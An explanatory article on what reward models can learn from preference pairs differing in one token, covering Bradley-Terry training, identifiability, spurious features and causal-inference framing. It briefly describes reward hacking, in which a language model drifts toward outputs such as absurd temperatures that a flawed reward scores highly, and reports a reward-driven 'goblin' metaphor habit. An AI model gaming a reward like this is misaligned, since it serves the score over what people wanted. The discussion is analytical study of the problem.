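# What a Reward Model Can Infer from Preference Pairs That Differ in a Single Token

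## Preference pairs, single-token edits and the reason for a preference

A reward model gives a numerical score to a piece of text, usually a chatbot's answer, so that better answers get higher scores. Developers train it on pairs of answers to the same question, in which people, or AI systems standing in for them, have marked the answer they prefer. The mark doesn't include the reason for the preference. When two answers differ in many ways, any of the differences may have been the reason. If only one word or number differs, the reason must involve that word or number, unless the choice was careless. This still doesn't identify the reason, because a single word can be true, polite, long and common all at once.

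### Tokens, pairs and scores

Language models read and write text as a sequence of tokens, which Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes as words, parts of words or single characters. A program called a tokeniser splits the text, and each family of models has its own. Tokens do not always match what a reader would count as one unit. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025) points out that Llama and Gemma, two families of openly available models, use different tokens for a string at the start of a word and the same string inside a word, so two tokens may differ only in a leading space.

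A prompt is the text a user gives the model, and a response is the text the model returns. A preference pair consists of one prompt, two responses to it, and a label that marks the preferred response as "chosen" and the other as "rejected". *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026), a monograph on the theory of deep learning, gives the usual reason for collecting comparisons instead of grades. A rater may not know whether a response deserves a 7.3 or an 8.1 but still be confident about which of two responses is safer or more accurate.

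Developers usually build a reward model from a language model. The model reads the prompt and response as one sequence, such as "What is the capital of France?" followed by "Paris", an example from *Probing Preference Representations* (2025). A small added layer then turns the model's internal representation at the last token into a single number, the score. This is an explicit reward model. An implicit reward model instead computes its score from the probabilities a language model assigns to the response.

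The score then stands in for human judgement. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a language model writes responses to many prompts, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring responses more probable. Developers normally subtract a penalty for drifting away from a reference model, which is usually the language model as it stood before this stage. Training tries to make the average of the following quantity as large as possible:

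$$r(x,y) - \beta\,\big[\log \pi(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big]$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the response, $r$ the score, $\pi(y \mid x)$ the response's probability under the model being trained, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ its probability under the reference model. $\beta$ sets how strongly the model is penalized for drifting from the reference model. Zhao explains that the penalty is partly meant to keep the language model near the kind of text the reward model was trained on. A simpler way to use the score is rejection sampling, which trains the model on the best-scoring of several generated responses.

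RLHF is now one of several training stages. Where a program can check the answer, as in much of mathematics and coding, developers also train on the result of the check. Lambert assigns preference training to areas where quality is harder to specify, namely style and what Lambert calls subtle human preferences. Nobody has a formula for the right answer in those areas, so the reward model has to infer from the labels what people liked.

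### The Bradley-Terry model

Getting from labels to scores takes an assumption about how scores produce choices. The standard one goes back to a 1952 paper by Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry on paired comparisons. In the Bradley-Terry model, the probability that a judge prefers response $y_1$ to response $y_2$ depends only on the difference between their scores:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

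The logistic function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Two responses with equal scores each win half the time. A lead of 1 gives a 73% chance of winning, and a lead of 3 gives 95%.

To train a reward model with adjustable parameters $\theta$, developers compute a loss for each pair, with $y_c$ the chosen and $y_r$ the rejected response:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y_c) - r_\theta(x,y_r)\big)$$

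The loss is about 0.05 when the chosen response scores 3 points higher than the rejected one, about 0.69 when the scores are equal, and about 3.05 when the chosen response scores 3 points lower. Training adjusts $\theta$ to reduce the average loss over all pairs. This is logistic regression on score differences.

The loss depends only on two scores and a label, so it does not take the labeller's reason into account. Any property of the text that helps the network score the chosen response above the other will lower the loss, whether or not the labeller cared about it. Zhao adds that real labels reflect fatigue, unclear instructions and disagreement about values, all of which the formula treats as part of the same randomness.

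### One question, two answers, four reasons

Suppose a prompt asks for the boiling point of water at sea level. One response is "100 °C", the other is "90 °C", and the labeller prefers "100 °C". If each number is one token, the responses differ only in that token.

For some models this is literally true. According to Dutulescu, Ruseti and Dascalu (2026), in *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models*, newer Llama models and the latest open GPT models have a separate token for every number of one to three digits, while the Qwen models split numbers into digits. The token counts in *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States* (2026) illustrate the difference with a neighbouring case: 99 and 100 take one token each in Llama-3, but two and three tokens in Gemma and Qwen. Under a digit-by-digit tokeniser, going from 90 to 100 also makes the response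 longer. The one-token version is the cleaner of the two, and it still leaves at least four reasons that fit the label:

- The answer is correct.
- The number is larger.
- The number has three digits.
- The number is the one most often found near the topic in text.

A human reader dismisses the second and third reasons at once because people do not choose temperatures by counting digits, but that is background knowledge about people, which the pair does not contain. The fourth reason is harder to dismiss. A labeller who has forgotten their physics may well pick 100 because it looks familiar, and their label is the same as a physicist's.

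"The reason" for a preference can mean either what moved the labeller to choose a response or the feature to which the trained model's score responds, which one finds by altering the text and seeing how the score changes. The intended reason is the attribute for which the labeller, or whoever designed the data, meant the response to win. A spurious feature is an attribute that goes with the preferred response in the data but is not why people prefer it. If the labeller chose "100 °C" because it is correct, then the number's size, digit count and familiarity are all spurious, but a reward model that scored by any of them would fit the pair perfectly. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, 2025) names length and formatting as features on which learned rewards mistakenly rely. Zhao describes how raters reject short answers that leave out an important qualification,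 and the reward model learns that longer is better.

OpenAI's models had begun to use goblins and gremlins often in their metaphors, and the company's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traced the habit to a reward signal designed to encourage a playful, "nerdy" personality. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI audited, this signal tended to score outputs containing "goblin" or "gremlin" above outputs for the same problem without those words. The outputs also differed in other ways, so the figure shows only that the words were correlated with higher scores. To test whether the word itself raised the score, one would replace it with another, leave the rest of the text unchanged and score both versions.

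A labeller who picks one response may value it more, may have looked at only part of it, or may have missed the difference and fallen back on a default. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) proves that choice frequencies cannot distinguish these explanations without further assumptions, and that collecting more choices of the same kind does not help.

### What the data might settle

Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if unlimited data of a given kind would determine it uniquely, under stated assumptions. The reward is underdetermined if several reward functions fit the data equally well but disagree elsewhere. In the Bradley-Terry model, only differences between scores enter the formula, so adding the same amount to every score for a prompt changes no probability. The differences are therefore identifiable for responses that people actually compare, but the absolute level is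 not. The comparisons also have to connect the items. If annotators compare code only with other code, the data give no basis for ranking a piece of code against a poem, as *ResponseRank* (2025) explains.

An arbitrary zero point in the reward does no harm, but uncertainty about which attribute earns the score matters much more. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar note that if two attributes always occur together in the data, no method can separate their effects. If they occur together often but not always, the effects are identifiable in principle, but estimating them takes a lot of data. Completeness and length are an example, because complete answers that are also brief exist but are rare. A developer can then collect more of the same data, but if the attributes always occur together, a different kind of data is needed.

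For the boiling-water pair, it helps to keep apart three things that data might settle.

A reward model can easily match the labeller's choice on this pair. It only has to score "100 °C" above "90 °C", and all four reasons lead to that ranking.

However, the four reasons can lead to different labels on similar new pairs. The table below gives the preferred number under each reason in three further comparisons. The last comparison uses the fact that water boils at about 90 °C at an altitude of 3,000 metres.

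| New pair | Correct | Larger | Three digits | Most common near the topic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sea level: 100 or 80 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Sea level: 100 or 110 | 100 | 110 | tie | 100 |
| 3,000 metres: 100 or 90 | 90 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

A thousand pairs like the one in the top row would not help identify the reason for the preference, since every candidate reason predicts the same labels. A reward model could agree with every label and still be scoring by size. Developers usually test a reward model by measuring how often it agrees with labels on pairs they held back from training. If those pairs come from the same source as the training pairs, they tend to share the same coincidences, so high agreement may not show which reason the model learned.

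Scores are hardest to determine for text unlike the training data, including text written to score highly. RLHF routinely produces such text because it trains the language model towards responses that the reward model scores higher. If the score grows with the size of the number, training pushes the language model towards 500 °C and then 5,000 °C, temperatures that no labeller ever saw in a comparison. If the score depends on the number having three digits, 999 °C scores as well as 100 °C. This general pattern is called reward hacking, in which a language model finds responses that score well but don't serve the score's purpose. The penalty for drifting from the reference model slows this down but doesn't change which feature the score rewards.

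### Why a small edit might help, and why it might not

The argument for small edits is that they leave fewer possible explanations for a preference. D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions*, argue that ordinary pairs differ in many respects, some of them irrelevant to the preference, so the training process has to identify which difference led to the label. If a labeller preferred a courteous paragraph ending in "100 °C" to a curt "90 °C", the reason could be the courtesy, the length or the presence of an explanation, as well as the temperature. A pair that differs only in the temperature token rules out the other three.

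Linguists have long used minimal pairs. *BLiMP* (Warstadt, Parrish and colleagues, 2019), a test of grammatical knowledge in language models, defines a minimal pair as two minimally different sentences, one acceptable and one not, such as "The cats annoy Tim" and "The cats annoys Tim". For reward models, a minimal pair is a preference pair whose responses are the same except for one small edit, which can be as small as a single token.

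A counterfactual pair, by contrast, consists of a response and a rewrite meant to change only one chosen attribute. A minimal pair limits how much text changes, which doesn't guarantee that only one attribute changes, and changing only one attribute may require a large edit. Making an answer less formal while keeping its content may mean changing every sentence, while replacing 90 with 100 changes one token but alters truth, size, digit count and familiarity together. This is the main reason small edits may be less informative than expected. Making an edit smaller removes differences in attributes that depend on other parts of the text, but it cannot separate attributes that depend on the same token.

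The linguists' pairs face the same difficulty, since "annoys" differs from "annoy" in length and frequency as well as in grammar. Warstadt and colleagues deal with this by using 1,000 pairs with varied vocabulary for each contrast. Where possible, they also produce the same violation in two ways, changing the noun in one set ("that chairs") and the determiner in another ("those chair"), so that the grammatical fault stays constant while the edited word varies. It therefore takes the whole family of pairs to isolate the fault, and the people who designed them knew in advance which rule they were testing.

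Zhao warns that labels may become noisy and expensive when two responses are too similar. A labeller who skims may miss a changed digit.

Perhaps for these reasons, most experiments edit a phrase or more, even when researchers call the edits minimal. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues asked a stronger language model to revise answers while changing as little as possible, and the revisions still differ from the originals by 1,108 single-character edits on average. One revision corrects a count of Parisian restaurants from 2 to 3, which is close to a one-token repair, but also adds a remark about Paris as a culinary capital. The counterfactual rewrites in *DynaCF* (2026) keep a response's content but neutralise its formatting, verbosity or tone, which can change the whole text.

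Edits near the one-token limit are rare. *Selective Tie Learning* (2026) includes a pair of sentences that differ only in a small blue diamond inserted after a comma. The pair is labeled a tie, making it a neutral pair, which trains the reward model to ignore the difference. This suits a decorative symbol because nobody wants it to affect the score. A tie would be the wrong label for 90 and 100, because one attribute of the token should affect the score and the other three should not.

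## What comparisons determine mathematically

In the Bradley-Terry model a label gives information only about the difference between two scores, which equals the log-odds of the preference, meaning the logarithm of the probability that the first response wins divided by the probability that it loses:

$$\log \frac{P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x)}{P(y_2 \succ y_1 \mid x)} = r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)$$

If 88% of labellers prefer "100 °C" to "90 °C", the log-odds are 2, so "100 °C" scores 2 points higher. Explaining that difference requires connecting the scores to attributes of the responses.

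### One equation per pair

The simplest connection is a weighted sum. Let $\varphi(x,y)$ be a list of numerical features of a response and $w$ a list of weights, so that $r(x,y) = w \cdot \varphi(x,y)$. The equation above becomes

$$w \cdot \delta = \text{log-odds}, \qquad \delta = \varphi(x,y_1) - \varphi(x,y_2)$$

Training is then logistic regression on the feature differences $\delta$, as Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) explain in their survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective*. A feature with the same value in both responses cancels. If two responses have the same tone, their label contains no information about the weight on tone, however much the labeller cares about tone.

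Each new $\delta$ gives one linear equation in the weights. Together, the equations determine only the component of $w$ in the span of the $\delta$'s, the set of vectors formed by scaling and adding them. Adding to $w$ any vector perpendicular to all the $\delta$'s leaves every predicted label unchanged. *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (2026) extends the idea to nonlinear models by replacing $\delta$ with a "pairwise sensitivity vector," which describes, roughly, how the log-odds of a comparison respond to small changes in the model's parameters.

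Collecting more labels for the same pair makes that pair's equation more precise but doesn't add another equation. At 88% agreement, 100 labels give the log-odds with a standard error of about 0.31, and 10,000 labels reduce this to about 0.03. The developer then knows the sum of the weights almost exactly but still can't tell how it divides among the features.

### Three questions about numbers

Three of the features in the boiling-water example are whether the number is correct, its size (the number divided by ten) and whether it has three digits. Suppose labellers compare answers to three questions and agree 88% of the time on each. The numbers in every pair differ by ten, so the size feature differs by 1 or −1.

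| Question | Chosen | Rejected | Correct | Larger | Three digits | Equation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boiling point of water at sea level, °C | 100 | 90 | 1 | 1 | 1 | $w_1 + w_2 + w_3 = 2$ |
| Freezing point of water, °C | 0 | 10 | 1 | −1 | 0 | $w_1 - w_2 = 2$ |
| Minutes in an hour and a half | 90 | 100 | 1 | −1 | −1 | $w_1 - w_2 - w_3 = 2$ |

The first pair alone is consistent with putting the whole weight of 2 on any one of the features. It is also consistent with many mixtures, including (5, −3, 0), under which labellers dislike large numbers but care enough about correctness to prefer 100 anyway. These solutions give different predictions for new pairs, such as 100 against 110 at sea level.

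The freezing pair narrows the solutions to those of the form $(2+t,\ t,\ -2t)$ for any number $t$. Substituting this into the third equation gives $2 + 2t = 2$, so $t = 0$ and $w = (2, 0, 0)$. The three single-number edits together show that correctness is the only feature that matters, even though each edit changed at least two features.

The calculation worked because the correct answer always won, while the larger number sometimes won and sometimes lost, as did the number with more digits. It also assumed that the weights are the same for all three questions. If labellers cared more about correct arithmetic than about correct temperatures, correctness would need more than one weight, and there would be more unknowns than equations.

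A real reward model has far more weights. Liu, Shi and Sun report that LLaMA 7B computes its outputs from an internal representation of 4,096 numbers, and LLaMA 70B from one of 8,192. A linear reward on the smaller representation has one weight per number, so determining them all takes at least 4,096 pairs with independent differences. The representation also has no coordinate labelled "correct". When many weight vectors fit the comparisons, the training procedure selects one for reasons unrelated to the labeller.

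### A fourth feature

Now add the fourth candidate reason, that the answer is the one most often found near the topic in text. In all three pairs the correct number is also the commonest, so the new feature differs by 1 each time, exactly as correctness does. The equations still give $w_2 = w_3 = 0$, but the first weight has become a sum:

$$w_1 + w_4 = 2$$

All the weight may lie on correctness, all of it on familiarity, or any mixture of the two.

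A question with a familiar wrong answer separates the weights for correctness and familiarity. For example, labellers asked for the capital of Australia could choose between "Canberra" and "Sydney", which appears more often in text about Australia. Correctness differs by 1 and familiarity by −1, while the two numerical features don't apply, so the comparison determines $w_1 - w_4$. If 88% of labellers choose Canberra, the weights are 2 for correctness and 0 for familiarity. An even split would mean 1 and 1, and an 88% majority for Sydney would mean 0 and 2. A question about water's boiling point at 3,000 metres separates the weights in the same way, but with numerical answers.

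This answer also holds only for the chosen list of features. Labellers might instead reward whatever most textbooks print. Most textbooks print Canberra, so the four pairs cannot separate this fifth feature from correctness. Separating them would require a question that most textbooks get wrong. More generally, features can be told apart only if they vary separately in the data, a condition that causal theorists call latent positivity. The data cannot show that the list is complete, because one can always define another feature that agrees with correctness on every pair collected so far and differs from it elsewhere.

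### Comparisons as a graph

If we make no assumptions about features, each response has its own free score, and the data form a graph, with responses as points and comparisons as lines between them.

Suppose four writers answer the same question in four unrelated ways. An editor changes one token in each answer, and labellers compare each original with its edited version. The graph has eight points and four lines, which form four components. Adding 5 to the rewards of both responses in any component doesn't change any predicted label. The labels may establish that every original beats its own edited version, but they give no information about whether one writer's original beats another's original, or even another's edited version.

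The gap matters less if the four answers belong to four different prompts. A language model chooses only among responses to the prompt it receives, so scores for different prompts don't need to be comparable. When the answers share a prompt, the missing comparisons are the ones needed to choose between different ways of answering.

Statisticians measure how well connected such a graph is by the second-smallest eigenvalue of its Laplacian, a matrix built from the comparisons. *Ranking with Features* (2018) explains that this eigenvalue is zero exactly when the graph is disconnected, and that no method can then recover all the free scores. The paper's algorithm may still recover the scores on a disconnected graph, because shared features relate scores in different components. The graph of the three number questions, for example, has three components, and a label about freezing can affect a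 score for boiling only through the shared weights.

Reward models routinely rely on their features to connect separate comparisons. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) contrasts them with Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between two chatbots' answers. The paper cites more than 1.7 million Arena comparisons of 130 chatbots, over 26,000 per chatbot on average, which is ample for estimating a separate score for each. In reward modelling, a response usually appears in only one comparison, in which case $N$ responses have $N/2$ comparisons. Estimating a separate score for each response from random comparisons requires a number of comparisons that grows at least as fast as $N \log N$. Ordinary preference data are therefore as fragmented as the edited pairs.

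Sun and colleagues also find no theoretical reason to compare only responses to the same prompt. Comparisons across prompts would join components, but labellers would have to make judgements such as whether a correct boiling point is better than a correct capital.

### What Bradley-Terry training recovers

So far the labels have followed the Bradley-Terry formula, but real labels may not. In *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) therefore start from the data and assume no scores. For any two responses compared in the data, the preference rate is the share of their comparisons that the first response wins. They prove that, apart from constants, the Bradley-Terry loss equals the average Kullback-Leibler divergence between these rates and the reward model's predictions, with each pair weighted by how often it occurs. This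 divergence is a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ.

If some available reward function reproduces all the rates, training on unlimited data will recover the rates. If none does, training converges to the closest approximation, which depends on both the pairs the developer collected and the labellers' preferences. In either case, the guarantee covers only responses that were compared with each other.

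A simulation illustrates the second case. Pukdee and colleagues altered a set of preference rates so that no scores could reproduce them, while keeping the closest-fitting scores the same. As the sample grew from 128 to 131,072 comparisons, the typical error in the learned scores fell from 0.25 to 0.07. The predicted preference rates were still off by 6.6 percentage points on average, compared with 2.8 points for data that followed the formula. More data could not eliminate the error in the predicted rates, because even the closest-fitting scores don't reproduce the altered rates.

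One way of collecting data guarantees that the formula holds. If, for each prompt, the winner and the loser come from two independent sources, such as a good and a bad text generator, then the Bradley-Terry model fits exactly with the score

$$r(x,y) = \log \frac{p_+(y \mid x)}{p_-(y \mid x)}$$

where $p_+$ is the response's probability among winners and $p_-$ its probability among losers. A response that makes up 40% of the winners and 10% of the losers scores $\log 4$, or about 1.4. The score measures how typical a response is of the winning source. If the good generator also writes longer answers, then length contributes to the ratio along with quality, and the reward model is right, by its own standard, to reward both.

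#### Margin and connectivity

Pukdee and colleagues trace accuracy with limited data to two quantities, one of which is the margin, the true score difference between two responses. A large margin helps because only a large error in the estimated scores would reverse their order. A small edit can still create a large margin, since changing 100 to 90 can turn a right answer into a wrong one.

Connectivity generalises the graph eigenvalue to any class of reward functions. For two reward functions $f$ and $g$ in the class, one divides their disagreement on the compared pairs by their disagreement on the responses used for testing, and takes the lowest value over all choices of $f$ and $g$:

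$$\lambda = \inf_{f,g} \frac{\mathbb{E}_{\text{compared pairs}}\big[(\Delta f - \Delta g)^2\big]}{\text{Var}_{\text{test responses}}\,[f-g]}$$

Here $\Delta f$ is the difference between $f$'s scores for the two responses in a pair, and the variance is over responses to the same prompt. Connectivity is zero if two reward functions can agree on every training pair and still rank test responses differently, so it measures underdetermination. The paper's bound on the estimation error is proportional to $1/\lambda$.

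For linear rewards, $\lambda$ is the smallest eigenvalue of the average of $\delta\delta^\top$, measured relative to the spread of the features in the test responses. In the number example, if the test features are uncorrelated and each have a spread of 1, the boiling pair alone gives $\lambda = 0$ and all three pairs give about 0.1. Adding the familiarity feature to the list brings $\lambda$ back to 0, so the same three pairs are no longer adequate.

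Pukdee and colleagues also measured both quantities on real preference data. They trained a linear reward on fixed internal representations from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using 10,000 pairs from each of four datasets, and tested all four on UltraFeedback, a collection of general instruction-following responses. Another reward model supplied the test labels.

| Training data | Margin | Connectivity (× 10⁻⁴) | Accuracy on UltraFeedback |
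|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 10.8 | 3.3 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.9 | 74.8% |
| SHP | 8.8 | 15.1 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 9.0 | 82.2% |

SHP has the smallest margin but outperforms the two safety-oriented datasets, HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF, which the paper attributes to SHP's higher connectivity with the test data. Connectivity alone doesn't determine the ranking, since UltraFeedback comes first with lower connectivity than SHP. PKU-SafeRLHF also slightly outperforms HH-RLHF despite its smaller margin and lower connectivity. Four datasets are too few to establish much of a pattern. The pairs also consist of whole responses, so the experiment doesn't test small edits.

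### Pairs made by editing

Pukdee and colleagues caution in their discussion that the Bradley-Terry model "may be misspecified" when the preferred response is made by editing the rejected one, because the two responses are then no longer independent. For example, someone who sees the rejected response "The answer is 90 °C" can guess almost all of the preferred one. Pukdee and colleagues do not test this experimentally.

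The formula always fits if independence holds, but it can also fit without it. In the four isolated pairs, for example, labellers might prefer the original in 88%, 50%, 30% and 95% of cases. The Bradley-Terry model reproduces these rates if every edited response has a score of 0 and the originals have scores of 2, 0, −0.85 and 2.94. It could match any other rates between 0 and 100% too, because no response appears in a second comparison that could contradict the first. When each response's score can be chosen freely, the model's perfect fit to isolated pairs is therefore no evidence that labellers behave as it assumes.

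The warning does apply in a narrower case. If a program corrects wrong answers and the dataset always marks the correction as preferred, the preference rate is 100%, which no finite score difference can produce. *ResponseRank* points out a similar problem when each pair has only one label, as is usual. Without some restraint, fitting such labels can push the score differences towards infinity. In practice, the smoothness of neural networks helps keep the differences finite, but their size then partly reflects the network and the training procedure.

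Without shared features, the labels can test the model only if some responses appear in more than one comparison. Suppose labellers prefer 100 °C to 90 °C with log-odds of 2 and are evenly split between the wrong answers 90 °C and 110 °C. The Bradley-Terry model then requires log-odds of 2 for 100 °C over 110 °C as well. Shared features can provide a test even when the comparisons have no response in common. The pair 100 over 110 has the same feature differences as 0 over 10 in the freezing question, so the three-feature model predicts that 88% of labellers will choose 100. If only 60% did, at least one of the list of features, the constant weights and the Bradley-Terry assumption would be wrong.

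### Labellers with limited attention

The check on three temperatures is an example of the cycle test in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*. The test sums the log-odds around any closed loop of comparisons, counting each in the direction of travel. On a connected graph, some set of scores reproduces all the preference rates if and only if every such sum is zero.

Uneven attention can make the sums nonzero. The paper models the log-odds of a comparison as

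$$\ell = \eta + \beta\,\Delta$$

where $\Delta$ is the difference in value the labeller would find after full deliberation, $\beta$ measures the attention paid to it, and $\eta$ is a default, such as a habit of choosing the first or more familiar response. If attention is the same everywhere and there are no defaults, all the scores shrink or grow together and the ranking survives. If attention varies from pair to pair, the ranking may not survive.

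The paper gives an example with three responses A, B and C, whose true values are 2, 1 and 0. Labellers choose A over B and A over C about 60% of the time (log-odds of 0.4), and B over C 88% of the time (log-odds of 2). The majority is right in all three comparisons, but B's large win over C raises B's fitted score so much that Bradley-Terry training ranks B above A. Collecting more labels in the same proportions would make the fitted scores more precise but leave the ranking wrong.

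This test cannot be applied to isolated pairs because they form no cycles. The number of independent cycles in a graph is the number of comparisons, minus the number of responses, plus the number of components. For the four edited pairs, that is 4 − 8 + 4 = 0. The paper runs the test on Chatbot Arena votes, treating each chatbot as one item. Removing ties and rarely compared pairs leaves 15,001 votes on 74 pairs of 32 chatbots, which gives 43 independent cycles. Cyclic patterns account for 4.2% of the variation in the log-odds, compared with 2.5% expected from sampling noise alone (p = 0.008). The excess is evidence against a single score per chatbot. It need not come from inattention because, as the paper acknowledges, pooling votes from different people and prompts can also create cycles.

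Scores can pass the cycle test without measuring value. Suppose labellers add a fixed bonus for familiar answers, as in the familiarity feature. The bonus depends only on the response, so it cancels around every cycle and the test can't detect it. The fitted score is then the true value plus the bonus.

The formula also shows why preference rates can't separate value, attention and default. Log-odds of 2 for 100 over 90 could come from a value difference of 2 with full attention ($\beta = 1$), a difference of 4 with half the attention, or no attention and a default of 2. For any values and attention levels, some choice of defaults reproduces the observed rates exactly. The paper distinguishes comparisons that are hard because the responses are close in value from those where the difference is hidden. Both produce an even split, and in both the reward model gives the two responses nearly equal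 scores.

Low attention also makes labels much less informative. Suppose the attention level is known, there are no defaults, and two responses are known to differ in value by 2 points, but it is not known which is better. The paper's lower bound for finding the better response with at most a 5% chance of error is 2 labels at full attention and 325 at one-twentieth of that attention.

### Noise, scale and use

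The calculation with three questions depended on labellers sometimes disagreeing. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) studies comparisons between sequences of actions and finds that noisy choices can reveal more about a reward than perfectly consistent ones. Consistent choices reveal only which sequence has the higher reward, but under the assumed form of noise, the rate of disagreement also indicates the size of the difference.

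In the number example, if every labeller always chose the correct answer, the three equations would become the inequalities $w_1 + w_2 + w_3 > 0$, $w_1 > w_2$ and $w_1 > w_2 + w_3$. The weights (1, 0.5, 0) satisfy all three, so a reward model with these weights would agree with every label. But it would score 500 °C at 25 points and 100 °C at 6, because the size feature grows without limit while correctness adds only one point.

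Inferring the size of a score difference from disagreement requires knowing how the noise behaves. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) lets each response have its own mean score and noise level. Preference pairs alone can't determine both, because multiplying all the means and noise levels by the same positive number leaves every preference rate unchanged. The paper proves that both can be determined if each response is also judged against two fixed thresholds, giving the probability that its quality exceeds each one.

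Labellers may also be judging something other than what the model assumes. Much of the earlier work on learning from preferences assumed that people compare the total reward collected within two short clips of behaviour. In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) compare a clip of a car speeding towards a wall with one of a car that escapes a crash with a scrape. If the first clip ends before the impact, it has the higher total reward, but most people would presumably prefer the second. They propose that people judge regret, meaning how far the behaviour falls short of the best available decisions. They prove that unlimited comparisons of all clips determine the optimal behaviour under the regret model, but do not always do so under the total-reward model. The regret model also predicted people's choices better in a simulated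 delivery task. One can therefore infer different rewards from the same labels, depending on what one assumes the labellers were comparing.

Some of this ambiguity is harmless. Skalse and colleagues group together the reward functions that a source of data cannot distinguish, and ask whether they lead to the same result in the intended use. Rewards that differ only by a constant for each prompt do. A reward for correctness and a reward for familiarity lead to the same result only while the language model answers questions whose familiar answer is right. When a user asks for the capital of Australia, the first favours Canberra and the second favours Sydney.

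## When an edit isolates the cause of a preference

Rewarding correctness and rewarding familiarity lead to the same preferences unless the correct answer to a question is less familiar than a wrong one. A developer can wait for such a question, or can change an answer and see whether the preference changes too. In causal inference, the branch of statistics that studies the effects of deliberate changes, such a change is called an intervention. Replacing 100 with 90 is clearly an intervention on the text, but it may not be an intervention on correctness alone, because it could also change how familiar the answer is.

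### Potential outcomes

A patient has two potential outcomes, one with a drug and one without it. The causal effect of the drug is the difference between them, but a doctor observes only one. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar apply this idea to preferences. In their framework, the treatment is the full combination a labeller sees, a prompt $x$ and two responses $y$ and $y'$. The potential outcome $L(x; y, y')$ is the label the person would give that combination, 1 if they prefer $y$ and 0 if they prefer $y'$. Every labeller has a potential label for every possible combination, including the vast majority they will never see.

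Three assumptions connect these potential labels to the observed ones:

- Consistency: the recorded label is the one the labeller would give to the combination they saw.
- No confounding: the combination a labeller sees is statistically independent of the labels they would give.
- Positivity: every combination has some chance of appearing.

Under these assumptions,

$$\mathbb{E}[L(x; y, y')] = \mathbb{E}[L \mid X=x,\, Y=y,\, Y'=y']$$

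The left side is the share of all labellers who would prefer $y$, and the right side is the share among those who saw the pair. Suppose a developer edits "100 °C" into "90 °C", shows the pair to randomly chosen labellers, and 88% prefer 100. In the Bradley-Terry model, the score difference of 2 is then the causal effect of having 100 instead of 90 in this response, since the two versions are otherwise identical. However, the result doesn't identify which attribute of the token caused the preference.

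Editing helps with these assumptions to different degrees. Consistency holds almost automatically for whole texts. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar stress that confounding concerns who labels the texts, not what the texts contain. In their example, medical experts ask about niche topics, receive answers full of jargon, and also like jargon more than other people do. Editing one word in each answer would not remove the confounding, because experts would still be judging the medical edits, but assigning pairs to labellers at random would.

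Positivity cannot be achieved for whole texts because there are too many possible texts. But editing does supply combinations of features that language models rarely produce, such as a careful, courteous explanation that ends in "90 °C".

### From tokens to attributes

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar describe each text by a list of latent factors, such as topic, correctness and length, so that they can draw conclusions about new texts. They replace the positivity assumption with two others. Latent sufficiency requires the listed factors to determine the reward. Latent positivity requires every combination of factor values to have some chance of occurring. If both hold, along with consistency and no confounding, one can predict the label for a new pair from earlier pairs with the same factor values.

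A one-token edit makes latent sufficiency easier to satisfy. If each factor adds its own fixed amount to the reward, shared factors cancel, and the list of factors only needs to cover what the token changes. But a shared factor doesn't fully cancel if it interacts with one the token changes. For instance, a summary should be more concise than creative writing, so deleting the same word may improve a summary and harm a story. In that case, an effect measured on summaries doesn't carry over to stories.

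Latent positivity is harder to satisfy by editing only the answer. At sea level, no edit to the answer can give a correct Celsius temperature with two digits. Editing the prompt works better here, because setting the question at 3,000 metres makes 90 correct without changing either number.

The consistency assumption is also harder to satisfy when the treatment is an attribute such as correctness. Epidemiologists speak of "versions of treatment" when one name covers several exposures, and *Extending the sufficient component cause model* explains that a person may then have more than one potential outcome under the same named treatment. An editor can make a wrong answer correct by changing a number, changing a unit or inserting "not". If labellers react differently to these edits, correctness has no single effect to estimate.

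Random assignment doesn't separate attributes that occur together in a text. *How to make causal inferences using texts* discusses an experiment in which people rate political candidates after reading biographies, some of which mention military service. The researcher can assign the biographies at random, but those that mention military service may also differ in other ways. Comparing average ratings then gives the effect of military service only if the unmeasured features are independent of it or don't affect the ratings. *The Confounder Trap* (2026), a paper on causal inference with text, describes a reader who perceives the attribute of interest and the confounding attributes from the same words. A developer who edits a single token therefore has to create independence across many pairs.

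*Isolated Causal Effects of Natural Language* (Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael, 2024) distinguishes the natural effect of a feature of a text from its isolated effect. For example, texts with factual errors may also use inflammatory language. The natural effect of the errors includes the effects of whatever usually accompanies them, while the isolated effect is that of the errors alone, averaged over a chosen range of surrounding text. A one-token edit keeps the surrounding text identical, which removes differences in inflammatory language from the comparison, but it measures the effect in only one context.

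### When two good qualities go together

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar tested what happens when latent positivity is weak. They took responses from UltraFeedback, which come with scores from 0 to 5 for truthfulness and for following instructions, and generated labels from a reward they chose themselves:

$$r = \tfrac{1}{4}\,\text{truthfulness} + \tfrac{3}{4}\,\text{instruction-following}$$

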